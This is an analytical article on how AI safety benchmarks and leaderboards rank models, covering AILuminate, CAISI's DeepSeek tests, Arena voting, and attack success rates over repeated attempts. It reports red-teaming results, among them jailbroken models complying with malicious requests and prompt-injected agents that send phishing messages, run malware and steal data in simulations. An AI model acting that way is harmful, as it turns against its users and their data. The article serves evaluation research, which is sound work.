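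MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* reports on one anonymous chatbot in a trial of the test in Chinese, and gives the grade boundaries for each hazard as percentages. These boundaries imply that the reference's violation rate was about 32% for defamation and 60% for indiscriminate weapons. A chatbot could therefore have given violating answers to 89% of the weapons prompts and still got a Good for that hazard. A Poor requires more than three times the reference's rate, which is over 100% for nine of the 12 hazards, so a chatbot could not get a Poor on those hazards even if all its answers were violating.

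MLCommons calls the Chinese version a demo, and the high violation rates may be due more to unfinished AI judges than to unsafe chatbots. Still, a fixed limit on violations for a "Good" grade would have prevented this result.

The scale also loses grades if the reference system becomes very safe. Once the reference's violation rate falls to 0.2%, no chatbot can get a Very Good, because the cut-off for that grade is half the reference's rate, and a rate of 0.1% already earns an Excellent. At 0.06%, Good disappears too, and a chatbot whose violation rate rose slightly above 0.1% would fall straight from Excellent to Fair.

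A single developer can also change the standard for everyone else. Without Gemma, the reference would have been the third-best accessible system, whose violation rate was at least as high. Some chatbots rated Good might then have been rated Very Good.

### Errors near a boundary

Ghosh and colleagues consider the AI judges the largest source of error. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many harmless answers. The team uses the rates of missed violations and false alarms to calculate an upper and a lower bound for each score. The grading rule does not take these bounds into account, although the team concedes that they can span several grades.

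The team argues that the reference suffers from the same bias, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. But dividing one score by the other removes only errors that multiply both, and false alarms add to both. Suppose the judges catch every violation but also flag 2% of harmless answers:

| System | True rate | True ratio | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
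| Reference | 2.0% | 1 | 4.0% | 1 | Good |
| Safer chatbot | 0.5% | 0.25 | 2.5% | 0.63 | Good instead of Very Good |
| Less safe chatbot | 6.0% | 3 | 7.9% | 2.0 | Fair instead of Poor |

False alarms at the same rate for every system therefore push grades towards the middle. They also make an Excellent grade impossible, because even a perfectly safe chatbot would score 2%, twenty times the limit. The judges probably seldom flag plain refusals, so their false alarms would mostly count against chatbots that try to give a safe but useful answer.

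The choice of prompts adds more uncertainty. The chatbot with 108 violations was 12 below the limit of 120 for a Very Good against a reference of 2.0%. If the errors in the chatbot's score and the reference's score are independent, the standard error of that margin is about 13 violations. With a new set of 12,000 prompts, the same chatbot would miss the Very Good about one time in six.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) addresses such weaknesses more generally. It reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing the problems of an earlier MLCommons test, and that many more problems emerged in the following months.

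### Who gets the top grade

In the English results, MLCommons gave four systems a Very Good, eight a Good, two a Fair, one a Poor and none an Excellent. The Chinese trial put even more systems in one grade, with three Very Good, ten Good and two Fair. One reason so many systems got a Good is that the grade covers a wide range of violation rates, with the highest three times the lowest.

The selection of systems may also favour high grades. MLCommons chose developers of public interest and let sponsors include their systems. Its French and Chinese pages list systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia whose providers prohibit testing or asked for their results to be left out. A developer that expects a bad grade has a reason to do either. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* counts 109 models tested across all versions of AILuminate, while the English table lists 15 systems.

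The developers with a Very Good in English depend on whether open-weight and closed models compete together. This table groups the 15 systems by whether the public can download the underlying model:

| Comparison group | Systems | Very Good | Good | Fair or Poor | Developers with a Very Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft |
| Closed weights | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Anthropic |
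| Open weights | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Google, Microsoft |

Google is among the top performers because of Gemma; its larger closed model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was rated only Good. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table can't be used to determine which developer is safest now. But it shows that open-weight models can match closed ones on this kind of test. The only Poor rating went to OLMo, an older open model that MLCommons included as a control because its developers had done less to make it safe.

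Safety filters also affect grades. Two Mistral models got a Fair on their own and a Good with output moderation, which screens answers before the user sees them. Ghosh and colleagues note that developers can add such safeguards when MLCommons tests a model through their own service, which can favour hosted models over open models without added safeguards, as in Artificial Analysis' index.

Two systems also changed order between languages. In French, MLCommons gave Mistral Large with output moderation a Very Good and Gemma a Good, the reverse of their English grades. Readers can't tell from the grades alone whether Gemma did worse in French or the reference system did better.

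The newer *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses each chatbot as its own reference, measuring how much more often it gives unsafe answers under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a "Resilience Gap" of 7.57 percentage points. Ranking chatbots by this gap would favour those that were already unsafe. A chatbot that went from 30% to 35% would rank above one that went from 2% to 12%, although it would give unsafe answers nearly three times as often under attack.

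Some chatbots in the new test had gaps near zero or below, meaning they did about as well or better under attack. This differs from earlier results in Stanford HAI's AI Index, which reported that safety fell for every model tested. MLCommons plans to investigate the odd gaps with better judges.

### DeepSeek against American models

AILuminate measures every chatbot, including closed ones, against small open models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has measured open Chinese models mostly against closed American ones. At the end of September 2025, it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks covering capability and safety. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* lists the American reference models as Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's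 GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, the only one of the four with open weights.

According to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, malicious prompts were 12 times as likely to hijack agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 as agents running on American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data. In the jailbreak tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

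Readers can't tell from a multiple such as 12 how often the hijacking worked. The American rate can't have been above about 8.3%, because 12 times that is 100%, but it could have been far lower. A buyer would probably care whether the two rates were 8% and 96% or 0.1% and 1.2%.

BABL AI gives a single jailbreak figure of 8% for all the American models, so its summary doesn't allow a direct comparison between DeepSeek and gpt-oss. If the 8% is a plain average of the four American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three refused everything. DeepSeek's rate would still be nearly three times as high. On AILuminate's scale, DeepSeek would be graded Poor against 8% and Fair against 32%, but it would be far behind either way. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of this test, however, the 8% doesn't show how open-weight models compare with one another.

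The right comparison depends on what a buyer can use. A company choosing between DeepSeek and a hosted American chatbot needs to know how DeepSeek compares with GPT-5. A company that must run the model on its own computers can't choose GPT-5, so the comparison with gpt-oss is more useful. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative to Chinese models at the price and performance customers want. Such customers could use an open-weight comparison to see how much safety they would give up for a lower price.

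CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when the questions were in Chinese, about the same as R1-0528, and 7% when they were in English. CAISI had added questions to the test since its first DeepSeek report, and it warned readers not to compare scores between the two reports. To compare new models with the reference model after a test changes, evaluators have to retest the reference model.

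### Criticism of the comparisons

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation that placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation covered capabilities such as mathematics and software development, not safety, but critics objected to choices that would matter just as much in a safety test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's finding that the gap is widening with an Artificial Analysis index in which it has stayed roughly constant. It also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

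A Russian news article, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), reported two further complaints. The first is that the two benchmarks on which DeepSeek trailed furthest, out of nine, are not public, so outsiders can't check those results. The second is that CAISI's cost comparison excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive than DeepSeek. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests. Excluding the expensive models makes DeepSeek's price advantage look smaller than it would against all the American models.

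CAISI does not appear to have answered these critics publicly. In its account of the tests, CAISI said it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, to rule out errors in its set-up. That is good evidence that CAISI ran the model properly, but it does not address the choice of benchmarks or American models.

The suspicion that the 2025 evaluation was political has some basis in how the government presented it. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the evaluation, and South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted that the report described Chinese models as "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it helps explain why CAISI grouped the models by country, although DeepSeek's models also differ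 from most of the American ones in having open weights.

CAISI had chosen the models it would need to separate differences between Chinese and American models from differences between open and closed ones. Comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss on every safety test would show the first, since both are open, and comparing gpt-oss with GPT-5 would show the second, since both come from OpenAI.

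## Leaderboards built from head-to-head comparisons: adding a rival or removing a few votes

AILuminate compares every chatbot with the same reference system, but many other leaderboards rank each model by how often it beats the others, so its rank depends on which other models are included. Adding a model can reverse the order of two that were already on the leaderboard, even if the new model finishes last. Where people's votes decide each comparison, removing a handful of votes can also change which model ranks first.

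### A newcomer that finishes last

Suppose models A and B take five tasks, and A does better on three. A model's mean win rate is the share of its rivals it beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. With only two models, A has 0.6 and B has 0.4, so A leads. Then a third model, C, joins and finishes last on the three tasks A won, and between B and A on the other two.

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
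|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

A beats both rivals on three tasks and neither rival on two, so its mean win rate stays at 0.6. B beats one rival on three tasks and both on the other two, so its mean win rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7. C comes last with 0.2. B now leads, even though A still does better than B on three of the five tasks. B overtook A because B beats C on all five tasks and A beats C on only three.

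The reversal has some justification. With only A and B in the pool, the rankings don't show whether A lost tasks 4 and 5 narrowly or badly. C finished between them on those tasks, which suggests that A may have lost badly. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on which rivals happen to enter. If C had instead finished between A and B on the first three tasks and last on the other two, A would have scored 0.8 and B 0.4, doubling A's original lead.

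The principle that fails here is independence of irrelevant alternatives, from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. It requires the order of two candidates to depend only on how voters rank those two.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule that uses only the ranking on each task can satisfy all of these:

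- No single task dictates the final order.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the pool.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

The mean win rate fails the third condition. An obvious repair is to ignore everyone else and put A above B whenever A wins most of their direct comparisons. This doesn't always produce a ranking. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so each of the three loses to another. Under the mean win rate, models 1 and 2 tie, with ten wins each. Zhang and Hardt then add a fourth model, which model 2 beats on all nine tasks and model 1 on only six. Model 2 takes the lead by 19 wins to 16. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but a recount gives 16.)

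Arrow's theorem implies only that, under any rule of this kind, a newcomer could change the order of existing models in some conceivable case. It does not show that any particular leaderboard is unstable, or how often a newcomer will change the order. Under the mean win rate, no newcomer can reverse the order of two models if one beats the other on every task, because the stronger model also beats every newcomer that the weaker one beats.

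The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the size of the scores, such as the Safety Index's averages of grades, which don't change when a new entrant is added. But these rules need scores on different tests to be comparable. If failure rates range from 0% to 60% on one test and from 0% to 2% on another, the first will almost always decide the order. An evaluator can rescale both tests to the same range, but if the best and worst entrants set that scale, the ranking again depends on the pool, as it did when G reversed the order of E and F in the first section.

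### HELM and the advantage of having a weaker sibling

HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, ranked language models by mean win rate. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced it, raised concerns about ranking all models in a single order, because models involve trade-offs that different users will weigh differently. But it acknowledged that single numbers, though reductive, help people make decisions.

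In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) studied an early version of HELM with 37 models and 16 core scenarios (groups of datasets that test a particular use). The top two models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's XXL. Which of them ranked first depended on whether Cohere Medium, a smaller Cohere model, was included in the comparison.

The likely reason is that a larger model tends to beat a smaller one from the same family on every task, while a model from another company beats the smaller one on only some tasks. Perlitz and colleagues illustrate this with two models that score 10, 10, 10 and 12, 12, 8 on three tasks. The second model has the higher average and win rate. Adding a model that scores 9, 9, 9 makes their win rates tie at 0.67. Adding another model with the same scores as the third puts the first model ahead, 0.78 to 0.67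 (calculated from their example).

A developer could exploit this by entering many copies of its own model, each with one wrong sentence added in every scenario. As the number of copies grows, the original's mean win rate approaches 1, and a rival's win rate approaches the share of tasks on which the rival beats the original. With enough copies, a model would outrank any rival it beats on even one task. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect deliberate gaming, but they point out that releasing a model in several sizes has a similar effect.

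The effect can cancel out if every developer has the same number of sibling models. If A and B (without C) each enter with one slightly worse copy, A leads again, with 0.73 to B's 0.60. Real developers have different numbers of models, so a mean win rate favors those with many. A safety leaderboard meant to rank companies could include only one model from each, but someone would then have to choose between a company's safest model and its most popular one.

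Entering copies of a model adds candidates to the election. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses a manipulation that changes the votes instead, in which a developer deliberately trains its model on the benchmark's datasets. An evaluator can limit this by keeping the test secret, as MLCommons does, but secrecy doesn't stop a developer from entering several closely related models.

Perlitz and colleagues describe two more ways in which a win rate can mislead. One is how datasets are grouped. Suppose two models tie because each wins two of four datasets. Merging the two datasets that the first model won into one scenario makes it lose by one win to two, while merging the other two makes it win. An evaluator makes such a choice, perhaps without noticing, by grouping two tests of violent requests but counting two tests of privacy separately. Grouping also made HELM's top places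 less stable. When Perlitz and colleagues redrew the questions at random, two adjacent models at the top changed places 22% of the time with grouped datasets and 14% when each dataset counted separately.

Missing results can also change the ranking. Suppose one model beats 90% of its rivals on each of two datasets and none on a third, for an average of 60%, while another beats 80% on all three. If the first model's developer doesn't report the third result, and the leaderboard averages only the reported results, that model's average rises to 90% and it takes the lead.

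The choice of scenarios was also a large source of uncertainty. Perlitz and colleagues drew new sets of 16 scenarios at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking. They concluded that other, equally valid scenarios would quite likely have produced a different ranking and a different winner. But they could discard most of the questions within each dataset and get nearly the same ranking. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore get a more reliable ranking by adding new scenarios than by adding prompts to the existing ones.

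### Varied tasks make less stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how far irrelevant changes could alter the rankings of 18 existing benchmarks. For each of the 11 that rank models by win rate, they ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched the other four-fifths for the additions that would change this order most. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model moved at least half of the places available. On one test of image generators, the additions reversed the order of 40% of the pairs of top models.

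The other seven benchmarks average scores, so adding a model can't reverse the order of two others. For these benchmarks, the researchers gave some questions random answer keys. This brings all the models' scores on a task closer together without changing which model is expected to do best, so the task has less influence on the average. They searched for the mix of noise that changed the final ranking most. A critic could reasonably object that this amounts to changing the weights of the tasks, which is a relevant change.

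Both kinds of benchmark showed a trade-off between diversity and stability. Zhang and Hardt measure diversity as 1 minus Kendall's W, so 0 means all tasks rank the models identically and values near 1 mean their rankings hardly agree. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst noise reversed 12% of the pairs of models. OpenLLM, which mixes common sense, mathematics and science, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst noise reversed 54%. The correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates.

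These are worst cases that the researchers searched for. The harshest version of the noise test could keep as little as 1% of a task's original answers, which nearly removes the task. When it had to keep at least half, the worst noise reversed 13% of OpenLLM's pairs instead of 54%.

The trade-off still makes sense, because the more the tasks disagree on the order, the more the combined ranking depends on how an evaluator combines them. The four agent benchmarks in the first section had a Kendall's W of 0.10, or a diversity of 0.90 on this scale, higher than OpenLLM's. A single safety ranking built from them would probably depend heavily on the method. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package, lets evaluators measure both diversity and sensitivity on their own benchmarks.

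### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes instead of using tasks with right answers. A visitor enters a prompt, two models respond, and the visitor picks the better response or declares a tie. The votes reflect people's preferences, and common subjects include poems and film recommendations, so a high rank is weak evidence of safety. Arena still matters to safety rankings because the Future of Life Institute used its leaderboard to help choose which companies to grade.

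Models on Arena don't all face the same opponents, so a plain share of wins would favour those with weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each model *i* a strength *θ*ᵢ and assumes that:

probability that *i* beats *j* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance of beating the other. A model with a lead of 1 in strength has a 73% chance, and one with a lead of 2 has an 88% chance. Arena's method finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then sorts the models by strength. To include ties, it counts each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss. Only differences between strengths matter, so Arena has to fix one model's score. It set Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points.

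Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a third AI model can change the order of two others. In the earlier example of A, B and C, each task can count as one vote between every pair. With A and B alone, the fitted chance that A beats B is 60%. Adding C's ten comparisons makes B the strongest model and lowers that chance to about 42%, although A won three of its five direct comparisons with B. Bradley-Terry assumes that a single strength explains all of A's results, so A's two losses to C, the weakest of the three, also lower its fitted chance of beating B. With many opponents and varied prompts, adding one model will usually have much less effect.

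Arena has also published ranks that allow for sampling error. It resamples the votes many times (the bootstrap) to get an interval for each model's score. A model's rank is then 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Suppose X's interval is 1,250 to 1,270, Y's is 1,240 to 1,260 and Z's is 1,225 to 1,245. X and Y share first place because their intervals overlap, and Z is second because X's interval lies entirely above Z's. But Z's interval overlaps Y's, so the evidence that Y should rank above Z is weak. Formal rank confidence sets, explained in the section on employers, are a more careful way to handle such cases.

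### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change which models rank at the top. Checking every possible set of votes is impossible in practice, because a dataset of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs and vastly more sets of ten or a hundred.

Their method first fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes to find the top *k* AI models. It then takes one model just inside the top *k* and one just outside, and estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. To avoid refitting Bradley-Terry for every vote, it uses calculus to approximate the effect of giving a vote slightly less weight. It removes the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1%, and refits Bradley-Terry exactly on the rest. If the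 two models have switched places, the top *k* has changed and the search stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with the pair that has the next smallest gap.

Any reversal the method finds is certain, because the final step is an exact calculation. But the method can miss reversals, because the approximation may pick the wrong votes to remove. The true minimum may therefore be smaller than the numbers below.

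| Dataset | Judges | Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the top group by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |

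In the historical Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because the fitted statistical model gave them very low odds. Removing three votes swapped the fifth and sixth models, which changed the top five.

Both leading models came from OpenAI, so the change would not have affected which company came first. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, removing 92 expert judgements replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude-v1 in first place. That is 2.74% of the judgements, nearly 800 times the share needed in Chatbot Arena.

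Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions make MT-bench more robust. But when an AI model judged the answers, changing the leader still required removing 40 of 2,400 comparisons (1.7%), so expert judges can't be the whole explanation. MT-bench also had only six models, which may have been further apart in strength. In the same test on American professional basketball, where nobody disputes who won a game, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The gap between the top two probably matters at least as much as the quality of the votes, and Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more sensitive when gaps were smaller.

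### A worst case is not a typical sample

The main objection to these results is that they depend on removing the two votes that most affect the ranking, which nobody does when collecting votes. Huang and colleagues tested random removal by dropping 1% of each dataset, 100 times. The leader changed only in the dataset of visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, where it stayed the same in 77% of trials. Each of those trials removed almost 300 times as many votes as the worst case needed. When they removed only 0.1% at random, the leader stayed the same in 97% of trials.

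The worst-case test can also make a reasonably well-supported result look fragile. In the first section's example, hypothetical developer A failed 40 of 1,000 tests and B failed 60, a gap of about 2.1 standard errors. Removing 21 of B's failures, about 1% of all 2,000 tests, would put B ahead. Few people would conclude that A's lead was meaningless, because all the removed tests were ones B had failed.

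However, the random trials also suggest that Chatbot Arena had no clear leader to begin with. Removing a random 1% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by about a tenth of its standard error. If shifts that small changed the leader in 23% of the trials, the original gap was probably less than a tenth of a standard error. This is a rough calculation, but the trials that removed 0.1% of votes give a similar answer. The bootstrap intervals of two models that close would almost completely overlap, so an analyst could call it a tie without the vote-dropping test.

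Using intervals makes the ranks harder to change in most datasets, as the last column of the table shows, but removing votes can still change them. Changing the top group in Chatbot Arena took the removal of 29 votes instead of two. In Webdev Arena, one model's interval put it alone in first place, and changing that took the removal of 160 votes, or 1.5%. Search Arena is the exception. Changing its top group took 25 votes instead of 61, because another model can join the group without overtaking the leader.

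The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary if Arena collected similar votes again. It assumes that the votes are independent, which may not hold if the same people vote many times. The vote-dropping test checks whether the published order depends on a few particular votes and identifies those votes, so that someone can read the prompts and responses. This is useful for a safety leaderboard, where a few badly judged answers could otherwise decide the order without anyone noticing.

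The worst case also matters more when someone has a reason to cause it. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred manipulated votes among 1.7 million changed the top of Chatbot Arena, and another study that criticised large developers for testing several versions in private and publishing only the best result. If leaderboard rank decides which companies receive a safety grade or a contract, more people will have an incentive to manipulate votes or publish selectively, and random deletion is then the wrong model of the risk.

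### Rewording the prompts

A ranking can also change when the pool and the judges stay the same but the questions are worded slightly differently. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks, each in its original form and two reworded versions. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. An AI model rewrote the questions, with instructions to keep their meaning.

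| Benchmark | Task | Tau with synonyms | Tau with rearranged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | Finding answers in a passage | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Open questions on clinical cases | 0.89 | 0.87 |

With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means about 16 pairs changed order, and 0.98 means two or three did. Some models still moved several places. On SQuAD, substituting synonyms lowered GPT-4.1-Nano from eighth to 12th, and rearranging sentences raised GPT-OSS-120b from 14th to ninth.

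A large fall in scores didn't necessarily change the ranking much. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, by far the largest effect on that benchmark, but the order hardly changed because most of the stronger models lost similar amounts. On AMEGA, the average loss was only 1.25 points out of 50, yet more pairs of models changed places than on MMLU.

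The top model usually stayed the same across versions of the questions. On MMLU and AMEGA, GPT-OSS-120b came first in all three versions (calculated from the published scores). On SQuAD, Mistral Large had the most exact matches on the original questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini also came first on the original questions under the paper's two more lenient measures, which give credit for partly correct or similarly worded answers. So on SQuAD, the scoring rule mattered at least as much as the wording.

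Some of the synonyms also changed more than the wording. In an example from Kostić and colleagues, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities". A model that can explain the theory might fail to recognise it under that name, as a student might. Part of the fall in scores may therefore come from harder questions rather than sensitivity to style.

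In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes, including typing errors, extra spaces and added quotation marks. They ranked six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on each benchmark before and after a single change. The order differed in 63% of cases.

That figure counts any difference, even a swap between the two weakest models. Among six models, one swap between neighbours lowers Spearman's rho from 1 to 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave an average rho of 0.87–0.91, roughly what two swaps would produce. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt gave 0.63–0.67. Worked examples made the rankings more stable, raising rho to 0.95–0.96 for split words and added spaces, and to 0.73 for quotation marks and blank lines.

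The layout of the prompt changed the models' order more than the wording did. Paraphrases had little effect on most models' scores, while the marks and blank lines lowered some models' scores far more than others'. In the worst case, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with about 5 for Qwen 32B. Some of the changes in order may be due to chance, because Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once and couldn't separate the effect of a prompt from ordinary variation in a model's answers.

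Kostić and Romanou's teams mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so their correlations may not carry over to safety tests, where a small change in wording can decide whether a model refuses. *SafetyRepro* found reversals on safety benchmarks, but with only three small models. A safety evaluator could make rankings depend less on any one style of prompt by using several versions of the prompts, without running more tests. Perlitz and colleagues compared two ways to use the same number of tests on HELM, which had three sets of worked examples. Using more questions and picking a set at random for each gave more reliable scores than running every question with all three sets. The same approach should work for different wordings and layouts.

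## Safety tests where the definition of failure decides the order

Changing what counts as a failure can reorder a leaderboard even if the models stay the same, just as adding a rival model, dropping a few votes or rewording the prompts can. The designers of a safety test have to decide how many attempts an attacker gets, how harmful an answer must be before it counts as a failure, and whether a model is penalized for refusing harmless requests.

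### How many attempts the attacker gets

Many safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of scenarios in which an attempt to make a model misbehave succeeds. The evaluator may allow one attempt per scenario or a hundred. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in each of 100 scenarios. Model B has a 50% chance of failing on each attempt in 10 of those scenarios and never fails in the other 90. If attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios with at least one failure after *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ for A and 0.1 × (1 − 0.5ᵏ) for B.

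| Attempts per scenario | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

A looks safer when attackers get up to five attempts, and B looks safer when they get six or more. Attackers soon succeed in B's ten weak scenarios but fail in the rest, so its rate can't go above 10%. A has no especially weak scenario, but a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in most scenarios.

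In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied how randomly Llama 2 chat models pick their words. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a single try stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the models became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance.

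Comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study scored the first method on the most promising of 392 answers to each request, but scored the second on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

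### Did the order change in practice?

Anthropic publishes failure rates for repeated attempts in its system cards, the reports released with its new models. One of the tests it used was Agent Red Teaming (ART), a set of attacks on AI agents collected in a public competition. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's failure rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

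The next table gives further results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. All the models used extended thinking, which lets them reason before answering.

| Test | System | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Did the order change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed agent tasks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | No |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | |
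| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | |
| Coding, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | No |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 70.0% after 200 | |
| Coding with filters, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 12.5% after 200 | Yes, between the first two |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 10.0% after 200 | |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.41% | 27.5% after 200 | |
| Computer use, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with safeguards | 9.1% | 92.9% after 200 | Yes |
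| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards | 14.2% | 85.7% after 200 | |

The order stayed the same where the models were far apart. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were close in the 2026 coding test, and as with A and B, their order depended on whether failures were counted by attempt or by scenario. Each model faced 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 14 attacks (0.18%) succeeded against Opus 5, all in four scenarios, and about seven succeeded against Sonnet 5, in five scenarios. A difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance, so this is better evidence that the two models are about equally robust than that either is safer.

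The reversal for Sonnet 4.5 is just as small, since 85.7% and 92.9% match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14. The safeguards clearly did little against an attacker with 200 attempts, but a difference of one scenario doesn't show that they made the model less safe.

If a test allows enough attempts, nearly every model fails and the ranking can disappear. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the competition behind ART. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and every model failed at least once in each of the 44 scenarios. In a later test on 19 models, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attempt. After ten attempts, they succeeded in nearly all scenarios for most models. By July 2026, however, Anthropic had stopped reporting ART because its models had been at or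 near the best possible score for several releases.

The ranking can also change when testers keep trying within one conversation. Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate for single messages, 2.19%, but failed in 11.16% of the longer conversations, compared with 7.89% for the best model. Two models' failure rates rose by more than 54 percentage points, while those of all three Amazon Nova models fell. Buyers often can't make this comparison from developers' own reports. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2's failure rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns in an outside test, and that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figures.

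The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone with an automated tool may try thousands of times, and one success can be enough to steal a company's data. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

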